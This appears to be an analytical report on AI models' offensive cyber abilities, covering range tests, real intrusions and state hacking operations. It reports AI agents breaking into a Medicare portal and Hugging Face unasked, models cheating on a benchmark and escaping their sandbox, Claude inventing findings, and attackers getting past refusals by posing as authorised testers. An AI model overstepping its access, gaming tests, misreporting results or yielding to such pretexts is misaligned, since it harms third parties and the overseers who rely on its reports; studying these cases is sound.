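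A technique that a model works out for itself may be original to the model but already known to specialists. Only people who attack Active Directory for a living could judge whether the Astra models' techniques were new to the field. Still, working out an attack from experiments is much closer to what good security researchers do than running a toolkit, which was most of the job in the 300-server test.

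AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. OpenAI had based its rating of GPT-6 Astra mainly on zero-day exploits. Zero Energy is relevant to the other part of the definition of Critical, which is carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a high-level goal.

### How hard was the target?

The most serious problem with the test was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about crossing a network than about getting into one. The Last Ones also started the attacker inside, so the mistake doesn't undermine the comparison between the two ranges much. In the next version, AISI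 plans to test starting outside and starting inside separately.

Two of the network's protections were weaker than "hardened" suggests. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the system, because its underlying technology didn't work well on the simulated machines. This matters in an attack that depends on collecting such secrets. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onward, so a network fully up to date in November would have had fewer known flaws.

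The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no real users or leftovers from older systems. It is unclear whether this helped the models. A small network takes less time to explore, but real intruders often get in through a forgotten server or an employee who reuses a password, and Zero Energy had neither. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

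Protective software ran automatically, but nobody was watching the alerts or trying to remove the intruder. A 15-hour run would have given active defenders a lot of time to react.

AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. OpenAI later launched it with stricter limits on help with hacking and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users, so an ordinary customer would probably get much worse results. However, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

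### Five months against five hours

As Thesis9 points out, the model took five hours to pass a test that people had spent five months building. Most of those months went into work that an attacker never has to do, such as installing servers, setting up accounts and reviewing the design. Some coverage wrongly presented the result as a model doing in five hours what had taken people five months.

The time it took to build the range doesn't give even a rough estimate of how long a human attacker would need. A very good team might get through in two days or still be stuck after a month. To find out, AISI would have to test experienced network attackers who hadn't helped build the range, giving them the same starting machine, tools and faulty router. AISI's scale of human task times can't provide an estimate either, because it is based on much shorter tasks and excludes the ranges.

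The cost comparison is a little firmer. In the university network study, a professional tester cost $60 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay for less than three hours of testing. A person could hardly have mapped three Active Directory installations in that time, let alone taken over the most protected one. If a human team can solve Zero Energy at all, the model almost certainly does it more cheaply. However, AISI's figure covers only the model's usage, not the cost of running the test.

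### Longer operations

The three ranges come from one institute. The security lab Irregular ran a separate test of long attacks, CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to plan an operation, adapt as it goes and recover when something fails. Irregular reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. It never solved the tenth, so it must have averaged about 66% on the other nine.

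Irregular also gave both models short, self-contained tasks in attacking simulated networks. Astra succeeded on all of its attempts and Sol on 94%, a much smaller gap than on long tasks, where Astra was more than twice as successful.

Compounding errors could explain Sol's scores but not Astra's. A model that succeeds 94% of the time at each of 21 independent steps completes all of them about 27% of the time, which matches Sol's result. The same calculation gives Astra a perfect score on the long scenarios, but Astra failed 41% of the time. Either the steps in those scenarios were harder than the short tasks, or Astra could do the steps but sometimes chose the wrong ones. The second explanation would fit what Lin and colleagues saw on the university network, where ARTEMIS exploited flaws once it had hints but was worse at recognising promising leads.

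The tests also differ enough that Astra's 59% on Irregular's scenarios doesn't conflict with its 11 out of 11 in AISI's testing. AISI tested one network, and a model that can solve a particular network may solve it every time.

### Attackers and defenders in the same network

Unlike the ranges, the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition has people attacking and defending at the same time. In April 2026, seven security veterans in Las Vegas spent two days attacking a network in Texas, where ten student teams and one team of Claude agents each defended their own systems. The students had all won regional contests. The agents finished seventh with little help from Anthropic's staff.

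That result measures defence, but The New York Times reports that the human attackers were using AI agents too. Dan Borges had agents plant malicious software on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage of the attack. One agent installed the malware on Borges's own computer to find out what it did. No professional would make that mistake, and in a real operation it could have had serious consequences.

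Two other veterans, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack the team of AI defenders. While Cowen was getting lunch, one of the agents noticed that a team had installed new software. It looked up the software's default password, broke into the machine and passed the password on to the other agents. The attack involved no new flaw, but good human intruders also try to spot changes on a network and exploit them within minutes, and no person can watch every machine at once.

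Cowen and Anderson gave their agents narrow tasks and checked them for serious missteps. The competition showed how much agents could speed up experienced attackers, but didn't test whether the agents could have run the attack alone. It also took place about half a year before the Zero Energy tests, so the newspaper's judgement that AI couldn't yet match seasoned professionals may not hold for December's models.

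### Real networks, entered unasked

By then, AI agents had broken into real networks that nobody had asked them to attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the company's late disclosure of the incident, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

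This case is weak evidence of skill, because non-public files on a portal built to publish statistics may be seriously protected or may just sit at an unadvertised address. It is more worrying as evidence of behaviour, because the agent's research task had nothing to do with hacking.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, was much more extensive. While cheating on ExploitGym in July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

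At the same time, the agents got into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Booz Allen says a model found new vulnerabilities along the way and completed every stage of an attack by itself. The agents also identified a recently disclosed flaw in a Linux machine underneath their test environment, so they were looking for N-days as well as zero-days.

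The Hugging Face break-in answers the objection that models succeed only in simplified networks built for them. Hugging Face is a real company with real users, and nobody had arranged its servers for a test. The number of servers, 41, is a poor measure of difficulty because a single credential or flaw can open many similar machines. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, but none of these cases gives a success rate, because the public doesn't hear about failed attempts.

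OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved at Hugging Face. The models responsible were presumably closer to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If so, a real production network was an easier target than a small one that specialists had spent five months securing. That is plausible, because a large company runs far more software than any range, and an intruder needs only one weak point to start from.

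## What state intrusion operations need beyond finding flaws

Breaking in is only one part of a state intrusion operation, and often not the longest or most expensive. An intelligence service has a definite goal, such as reading a foreign ministry's mail or delaying a weapons programme, and can often achieve it only by breaking into one particular organisation's systems. It may have to keep its access for months without the victim noticing. If it wants to cause damage, the damage has to happen when its government chooses. By contrast, nobody had told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, and nothing depended on keeping that break-in secret.

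### The parts of an operation

An operation starts with intelligence on the target, including what software it runs, who administers its systems, which companies supply it, and which of its thousands of machines hold anything valuable. The operators also need infrastructure that nobody can trace to them, typically rented or hijacked servers that relay commands and receive stolen data. If one server leads defenders to the others, several operations may end at once.

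Security products recognise most public hacking tools, so careful operators write their own. Evading detection also depends on behaviour, because an administrator's login that looks normal at 10 a.m. may set off an alarm at 3 a.m. Persistence means keeping access after the victim restarts a machine or changes a password, and it usually requires several independent ways back in.

When a target has no internet connection, attackers need either a human agent to carry the software inside or a supply-chain attack, in which they corrupt a product the target trusts enough to install. Sabotage usually requires a rehearsal on a copy of the target, since a mistake on the real one could reveal the plan. Someone also has to take legal responsibility for the operation and make sure it doesn't expose another agency's work.

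### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges while replaying normal readings to the operators. A later version changed how fast the centrifuges spun. The sabotage code did nothing on systems that didn't match the layout at Natanz.

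The security company Symantec found that the early version of the worm used no Windows flaws and spread only through the files that engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers. The builders later added the four Windows zero-days it is famous for, an unusually large number for one piece of malware, so that it would spread more widely. The wider spread presumably helped outsiders discover it in 2010.

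Much of the work behind Stuxnet had little to do with finding flaws. Its builders had to know how the plant arranged its centrifuges. According to The New York Times, they rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type, including some that Libya had given up. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who got into the plant. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. If he is right, well under half paid for both finding flaws and writing the sabotage code. Development cost excludes the spies and the test centrifuges, so finding flaws was probably a small part of the whole operation.

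### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attackers reached their targets through a supplier. The United States attributes the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. The attackers had broken into the company's network by September 2019. They first added harmless code to Orion as a test, then added a backdoor months later. From March 2020, customers installed the backdoor with an ordinary update that carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature.

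About 18,000 SolarWinds customers received the backdoor. The White House later said the attackers went further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6% of the organisations they could have entered. Ignoring the rest helped keep the operation secret. The backdoor also waited up to two weeks before doing anything, checked for security tools and disguised its traffic as Orion's. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, discovered the backdoor in December 2020, some 15 months after the attackers entered SolarWinds.

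The SolarWinds attackers needed no flaw to get their backdoor onto customers' machines. The company never established how they first got into its network. The possibilities it listed included a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing and deception, so finding flaws may have contributed one important step or none. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated from the amount of work he saw that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, but nobody outside Russia can check that number.

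### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft, sorts attackers into five levels by what they can put into a single operation:

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
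| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state services, standard operations | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top state services, highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

Attackers at the top two levels can also draw on state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

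AI has weakened the link between budget and skill for lower-level attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of Zero Energy's research domain for a median of $168. Even a level 1 attacker could afford that, if they could get the model without its safeguards. Upper-level operations are harder to make cheaper, because much of the money pays for things other than work at a computer.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

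Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic considers the group Chinese and state-sponsored. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. If that means four or five, the success rate was around 15%.

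Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But people made most of the decisions that could have ruined the operation. They chose the victims, built the attack framework and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. They also decided when to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

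In one sequence, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the operator took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack. At that ratio, one operator could in theory run between seven and about 120 such sequences at once. The true number was presumably much lower, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery.

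Using Claude also exposed the group's activity to Anthropic, which detected it in mid-September 2025, spent ten days working out its extent and banned the accounts. An intelligence service that uses a foreign company's model to carry out an attack gives that company a record of its requests.

Other attackers soon used AI agents in a similar way. According to Trend Micro, one group compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the group throughout, from breaking in to moving between machines, and in some cases the group stole the data it was looking for.

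### Four days in Taiwan

In August 2026 the Israeli company Dream reported that AI agents had broken into an Asian government's systems. Dream didn't name the country, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack on its agencies. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working in parallel. The agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

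The agents found weak passwords and test features that the developers had left open to the public, and used no undisclosed flaws. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the system calculated a 99% chance that the stolen accounts would also open internal systems, and that 84 of the 85 did. All the accounts relied on the same missing check, so the system in effect made one correct prediction rather than 84. A better sign of progress is that separate agents rechecked the findings and discarded seven false ones, a job that people had done in the 2025 campaign.

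How autonomous the attack was depends on whether the human setup is counted. Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) describes agents that decided what to do next without human intervention, but it also quotes the ministry calling the attack a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI. The security firm Tenable calls it "near-autonomous." In Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an industry executive points out that people still picked the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework. They also reportedly got past the models' refusals by presenting the attack as an authorised test. After that, the agents chose which systems to map, which methods to try and when to move on to new organisations.

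Accounts also differ on how far the attack spread. Lagonsin writes that the agents moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but SecureWorld reports only that they scanned such organisations for weaknesses. The ministry said that the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Dream, which sells its services to governments, is the only source for most of the technical detail. It thinks the operator spoke Chinese but hasn't linked the attack to any state, so it isn't certain that this was a state operation.

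### The Binance theft

The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 depended much more on deceiving people. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to a November report in Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, holding fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

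The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that no other step needed AI. By his account, people chose the victim, planned the theft and won the trust of those they deceived, while AI only gave them a new weak point to attack. A model that found software flaws faster probably wouldn't have shortened those months by much.

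### How much of an operation AI can do

AI is already very good at the technical side of target intelligence. In Taiwan, the agents started from a single government website and mapped 21 connected systems. AI can also research people. In a 2024 experiment with about 100 participants, Heiding and colleagues had a model look up each person online and write them a deceptive email. These emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails written by human experts, while ordinary spam got 12%.

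Judging which systems and data matter is harder to automate. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that an agent can map 21 systems in four days but can't know which of them is important to the organisation. That may be too strong, because in the 2025 campaign Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and people only approved the final selection. But nobody has published a comparison of Claude's choices with an experienced analyst's.

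The known AI-run operations hid their infrastructure badly. Researchers recovered nearly 1,400 of the Taiwan attackers' working files. Another campaign left exploit scripts, victims' source code and operators' logs on 13 servers in Hong Kong, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). Tenable describes a third case, in which a misconfigured agent exposed an operator's entire workspace. These cases don't show how common such carelessness is, because operators who hid their servers well wouldn't appear in the reports.

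Most of the tools were ordinary too. The group that Anthropic caught relied overwhelmingly on public penetration-testing software, and wrote new code mainly to connect it to Claude. The attackers on the Hong Kong servers did have a previously unknown program for controlling hijacked machines, but it isn't clear whether a model helped write it. GPT-6 Astra built the tools it lacked when working on Zero Energy, which suggests that custom tools are no longer much of an obstacle for the best models. Agents can also repair their attacks quickly. In an extortion case that Tenable cites, one worked out why a step had failed and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds.

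There is less evidence on persistence. In Taiwan, the agents established lasting access to a government web application. In the 2025 campaign, Claude created a hidden account to allow later access to one victim's database, and the group apparently passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. These cases show that agents can set up a way back in, but not that they can keep it for a year while the victim replaces machines and changes passwords.

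Models have also made little visible progress on the parts of an operation that depend on trust or physical access. Persuading an engineer to carry software into a guarded plant is very different from writing a convincing email, and no public case shows an AI recruiting such a person. A supply-chain attack is closer to ordinary hacking because the supplier also has a network, and the agents in Taiwan looked for weaknesses at the government's technology suppliers. The difficult part of the SolarWinds supply-chain attack was staying unnoticed inside the supplier for over a year.

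AI may need copies of the target for rehearsal more than people do, because it gains so much from repeated attempts. Copying a network is cheap if the attacker knows how it is set up, but somebody still has to obtain physical equipment such as centrifuges. Agents can coordinate with one another, as the eight in Taiwan did, and Claude kept detailed notes so that one operator could take over from another. However, no model can give an operation legal authority, and avoiding interference with another agency's work requires that agency's agreement.

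### Staying hidden

Evasion is the one part where a direct test showed almost no progress. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol a set of 22 short tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It never failed in the two categories other than evasion, so both unsolved tasks must have been evasion tasks. Its 52% average on evasion may therefore combine two tasks it couldn't do with others it did well. If there were six evasion tasks, for example, Astra would have averaged 78% on the other four. The task set is small. Irregular also compared the models only with each other, so we don't know how a good human operator would have scored.

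Poor feedback, which also makes good ciphers hard for models to attack, might explain the lack of progress. Intruders who have set off an alert often see nothing unusual, and may learn about it days later when they lose access. Attackers can buy a security product and test malware against it in private, but they can't test their methods that way on the people who read its alerts.

Tests with active defenders would measure this skill much better, but they are rare. In May 2026 AISI was building evaluations with active defences, according to The Decoder. Zero Energy still had no defenders, so it doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* notes. The collegiate contest in April had defenders, but experienced people directed the attacking agents, and stealth didn't decide the result. No model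 seems to have a published success rate against a working security team.

Booz Allen came somewhat closer when it tested 18 models on a realistic company network and scored them from the network's own logs. Seventeen got in, four gained full control of the domain, and one completed every stage of the attack. Scoring from logs prevents a model from earning points for invented successes. It also means that every action that earned points left a trace a defender could have found. The score measured how far a model got, so models lost no points for being easy to detect.

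Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC found that the agent frameworks behind them were fast, cheap and thorough, but also noisy and easy to detect. It warned that future frameworks might focus more on stealth. Most of today's frameworks come from security testing, where clients have usually agreed to the attack and staying hidden is often not a goal. Some of the noise may therefore reflect the frameworks' design more than the models' abilities.

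### Whether volume can replace secrecy

Evasion, judgement and human sources could remain a human advantage for some time. The SolarWinds attackers succeeded partly because they left alone thousands of organisations they could have accessed, and that restraint conflicts with the design of an agent framework built to follow every lead. The attackers in Taiwan took data from a government but lost their methods, files and access within weeks. An intelligence service that wanted to read that government's mail for years would consider this a failure.

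Others argue that speed makes some of the old skills unnecessary. Amir Becker of Dream told Lagonsin that people used to be the limit on such operations, which took a sophisticated team, a budget and months of work. The dates support this argument. Tenable says the attack ran from 1 to 4 July, and SecureWorld reports that the ministry began issuing warnings on 20 July, more than two weeks after the attackers got the personnel records. Attackers who only want to copy data once need to stay hidden only until they finish copying, and AI makes that time much shorter.

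Which view is right depends mostly on the attacker's goal. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of breaking into any one organisation. A thief who attacks 1,000 of them will break into about 20, and may not care which. A state that needs one particular ministry still has a 2% chance, and each failed attempt may warn the defenders. Attacking many targets is also of little use to a state that must stay hidden inside a power grid until a war begins. A state service can still gain a lot by giving routine work to AI agents and keeping its best people for the few targets that need them, which is roughly what the group in Anthropic's case did.

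British officials leaned towards the second view over the autumn, with reservations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in September the NCSC's Dave Chismon expected attackers to benefit more, because defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely. Software makers were then releasing record numbers of patches, but attacks hadn't risen to match. The marked rise that the agency reported in November suggests the lag was short. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale.

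On 1 December, after AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's judgement that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and warned against reading the results as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

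Detection helps a company only if it has someone to read the alerts and act on them in time. The NCSC also expects openly downloadable models to reach comparable skill during 2027. Attackers who run such a model on their own computers won't leave a record with an AI company, so investigators won't be able to discover them the way Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign.

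## Whether the models do expert work or fast routine work

People can accept every result so far and still disagree about whether models match elite hackers. One person looks at GPT-6 Astra's browser exploit and sees the work of a top researcher, finished in two days. Another sees a machine trying ordinary ideas until one works. The claim that models match elite hackers needs four premises, and the argument for it fails if any one of them is false:

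1. The tests require the skills that make people elite.
2. Models do as well on those tests as elite people would.
3. No person did the hard part for them.
4. The targets were ones that elite hackers face.

The argument fails for top state operators, because almost no test has required a model to stay hidden from people looking for it. It comes much closer to holding for contest finalists and for browser and kernel researchers.

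### Routine, expert and original work

Sceptics say the tests reward patience and knowledge of published tricks, while elite hackers stand out for judgement and invention. Whether the sceptics are right depends on which work counts as routine.

Work is routine if a competent professional could do it by following a known procedure, given enough time. It is expert if it takes judgement that people normally get only from years of practice, such as seeing which of fifty crashes are exploitable. It is original if the method is new to specialists, not just to the person or model using it. Elite hackers mostly do expert work and only occasionally original work, so a model could match them without inventing much.

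Applying a known technique to ten thousand programs is routine by these definitions, even though no human team could finish the job. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a system that extracts the pattern behind an old flaw and searches other projects for the same mistake. Each search is routine, although designing the system took expertise.

A familiar type of bug that everyone missed for decades is harder to classify. OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's kernel, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. Every kernel researcher knows to look for those, so the find wasn't original. Whether it took expert skill depends on how hard the mistake is to see, and we can't judge that from the bug's age. If a kernel researcher would have spotted it within an hour of opening the file, the models did routine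 reading that nobody had got around to.

The clearest example of a new combination of known steps is an attack that overloads web servers. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* credits it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which combined two methods that had been public for about ten years. One makes a server set aside a lot of memory for a tiny message, and the other stops the server from freeing it. A home computer could make a vulnerable server unreachable within seconds. Each method was routine by itself, but the post's author had reviewed the compression scheme involved at Google in 2012 and never considered this attack. That makes the combination hard to call obvious, so it counts as modestly original. Calif also credits a human researcher, Quang Luong, with discovering the exploit, and it isn't clear how much of the idea came from him and how much from Codex.

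OpenAI has made the boldest claim about new hacking techniques. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline that the company ran on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the agents reproduced 1,724 flaws and turned 948 of them into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI believes the agents used at least ten exploitation techniques that nobody had described before. Four help to arrange the kernel's memory, five gain extra rights by changing data, and one makes the kernel treat one kind of object as another.

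If OpenAI is right, this is original work. But OpenAI judged the novelty itself, and people who sell exploits to governments don't publish their methods, so someone may already be using a technique that nobody has described publicly. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. This weakens OpenAI's claim to have discovered the flaws more than its claim that the techniques are new. The 948 exploits presumably still relied mostly on known methods, as human research does.

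AISI, which had no stake in the model, also described the Astra models' work on Zero Energy as original research. The criticism that tests require only known techniques was fair in 2025, but it is now out of date for exploits and for crossing networks. It still applies to deciding what is worth attacking, which the test designer normally does.

### Scores without elite opponents

A more basic problem with the second premise is that elite hackers have hardly ever taken the same tests as the models. Tests on known flaws also risk contamination, which is partly why Anthropic turned to testing Mythos Preview on unknown flaws in real software.

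Testing models on previously unknown flaws removes that risk but usually gives no success rate, because developers rarely publish their failed attempts. ExploitBench's newest flaws and FrontierCyber are the best compromises so far, but neither has a human score for comparison.

The Firefox withdrawals at Pwn2Own in Berlin offer a rough comparison between a model and elite hackers. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that researchers had found with GPT-5.5, and teams then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries, SiliconANGLE reports. If the patch was the reason, the model had found a flaw that up to five elite entrants were relying on. That would be striking evidence against the usual worry that models find only what good researchers haven't bothered to look for. But the timing doesn't prove that the patch caused the withdrawals, and nobody outside the teams knows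 which flaws they had that the model missed.

### Who did the hard part

People had some part in all the leading demonstrations, but not the same part:

| Demonstration | Chose the target | Built the framework | Directed the search | Confirmed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's zero-days | Anthropic | Anthropic | Mostly the model | Contractors and maintainers |
| Chrome chain, August 2026 | XBOW | OpenAI and XBOW | XBOW's researchers and the agents | XBOW, then Google |
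| Astra's browser chain | OpenAI | OpenAI | The model | OpenAI's experts |
| Linux run, October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | The agents, in fixed stages | Automatic tests, then researchers |

The Chrome chain is the best-documented case of people and models sharing the work. It led from a web page to code running outside the browser's sandbox, and Google paid $250,000 for it. Before language models, such a chain took a team of four six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months, according to *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026). XBOW's first submission took two months, and the winning one took six days, with about $40,000 of model use.

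XBOW's researchers split the job into searches, such as one for a way out of the outer sandbox. They chose targets, challenged results, redirected searches and decided which pieces to join. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read the code, tested ideas and built the exploits. A sceptic can reasonably say that the researchers kept the expert work and delegated the rest.

I think the comparison with Sol's solo results supports the sceptic, up to a point. Working alone, Sol solved 15% of FrontierCyber's challenges and none of the elite ones. It did far better in early August with XBOW's researchers, who also had a large budget, so their direction probably helped a lot. But less than a month later, OpenAI reported that its next model, Astra, had broken out of a browser without any technical ideas from people. Astra could apparently supply for itself what XBOW's researchers had added, at least on one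 target.

Accounts from people who use the models for this work also show the boundary between routine and expert work shifting. In 2025, Heelan wrote in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the models weren't about to replace expert researchers but could make them much more efficient, mainly on problems that fit in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs*, Netskope still found the model strongest when people gave it a narrow part of the system that it could inspect.

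*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a project in which engineers gave a similar model more freedom. The engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, while the model made useful choices about which parts of a compression library to test and which leads to drop. They estimated that building the same set-up by hand would take at least several weeks.

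*Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two linked flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI's researchers chose the target and checked the result, which can also be expert work, but that doesn't settle who did the hard part. Human exploit researchers often work on a target their employer picked, with tools other people wrote, and they still get credit for finding the flaw. It matters more whether someone told the model where the flaw was or how to exploit it. According to OpenAI, nobody told Astra either of these things for its browser chain.

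### Forty-one players and an assistant

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed how people and models divided up the work during a 24-hour university CTF, which the researchers ran with 17 new challenges. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never played a CTF, and only three counted as experts. The participants had a chat assistant running Claude models from 2025, and the researchers analysed 2,299 of its messages.

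Beforehand, most players said they would work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice they usually pasted in the whole challenge and wrote something like "solve this". They typically ran the commands it suggested within 23 seconds, and rejected fewer than 1% after reading them. When the assistant went wrong, weaker players tended to follow the same failing approach.

Players with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little. Of the players who knew AI but not hacking, 64% reached medium or high scores, though the percentages suggest there were only about 11 of them. The best players also gave the model hypotheses and relevant error messages, which it couldn't have got otherwise. Experienced users may simply have been stronger students, so the study doesn't show that teaching people to write better prompts would close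 the gap.

The researchers also ran four agent frameworks on the same challenges without human partners. The best solved 12 of the 17 in about four hours for under $100, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The weakest, using the same model, Sonnet 4.5, solved only three. Claude Code, a general coding agent not designed for contests, solved 11, so the main requirement seems to have been freedom to use ordinary tools.

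The best agent's developers then retried the five challenges it had failed, watching and occasionally stepping in. They solved two more, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough to have won the contest. Challenges were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the two must have been an easy one and a medium one. In one of them, the agent had used its whole budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person told it to read the code instead, fetched a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program.

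The person supplied common sense about a stuck process rather than elite hacking skill. The first-place finish is also somewhat artificial, because the developers knew which challenges had gone wrong and the human teams got no second chance.

### How much AI lifts novices and experts

If models did only routine work, we would expect them to help beginners a lot and experts little. The controlled trials roughly show this, but they used models from 2025.

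In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI. The participants attempted three complete attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also hindered the participants with AI, half of whom had at least one request turned down.

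In a second trial, on reverse engineering, 24 experts and 24 novices each solved one challenge with an AI assistant and one without. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports that the assistant raised novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. Experts identified standard algorithms two to three times faster with the assistant but showed no significant gain overall. In about a fifth of all sessions, a suggestion from the assistant led a participant to pursue a flaw that didn't exist.

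AI can do more for attackers than these results suggest. RAND gave the first trial's challenges to Claude Code with two models from early 2026. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. A person only had to deal with processes that hung. People with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had mostly failed the hard challenges, so the person had become the less capable member of the team.

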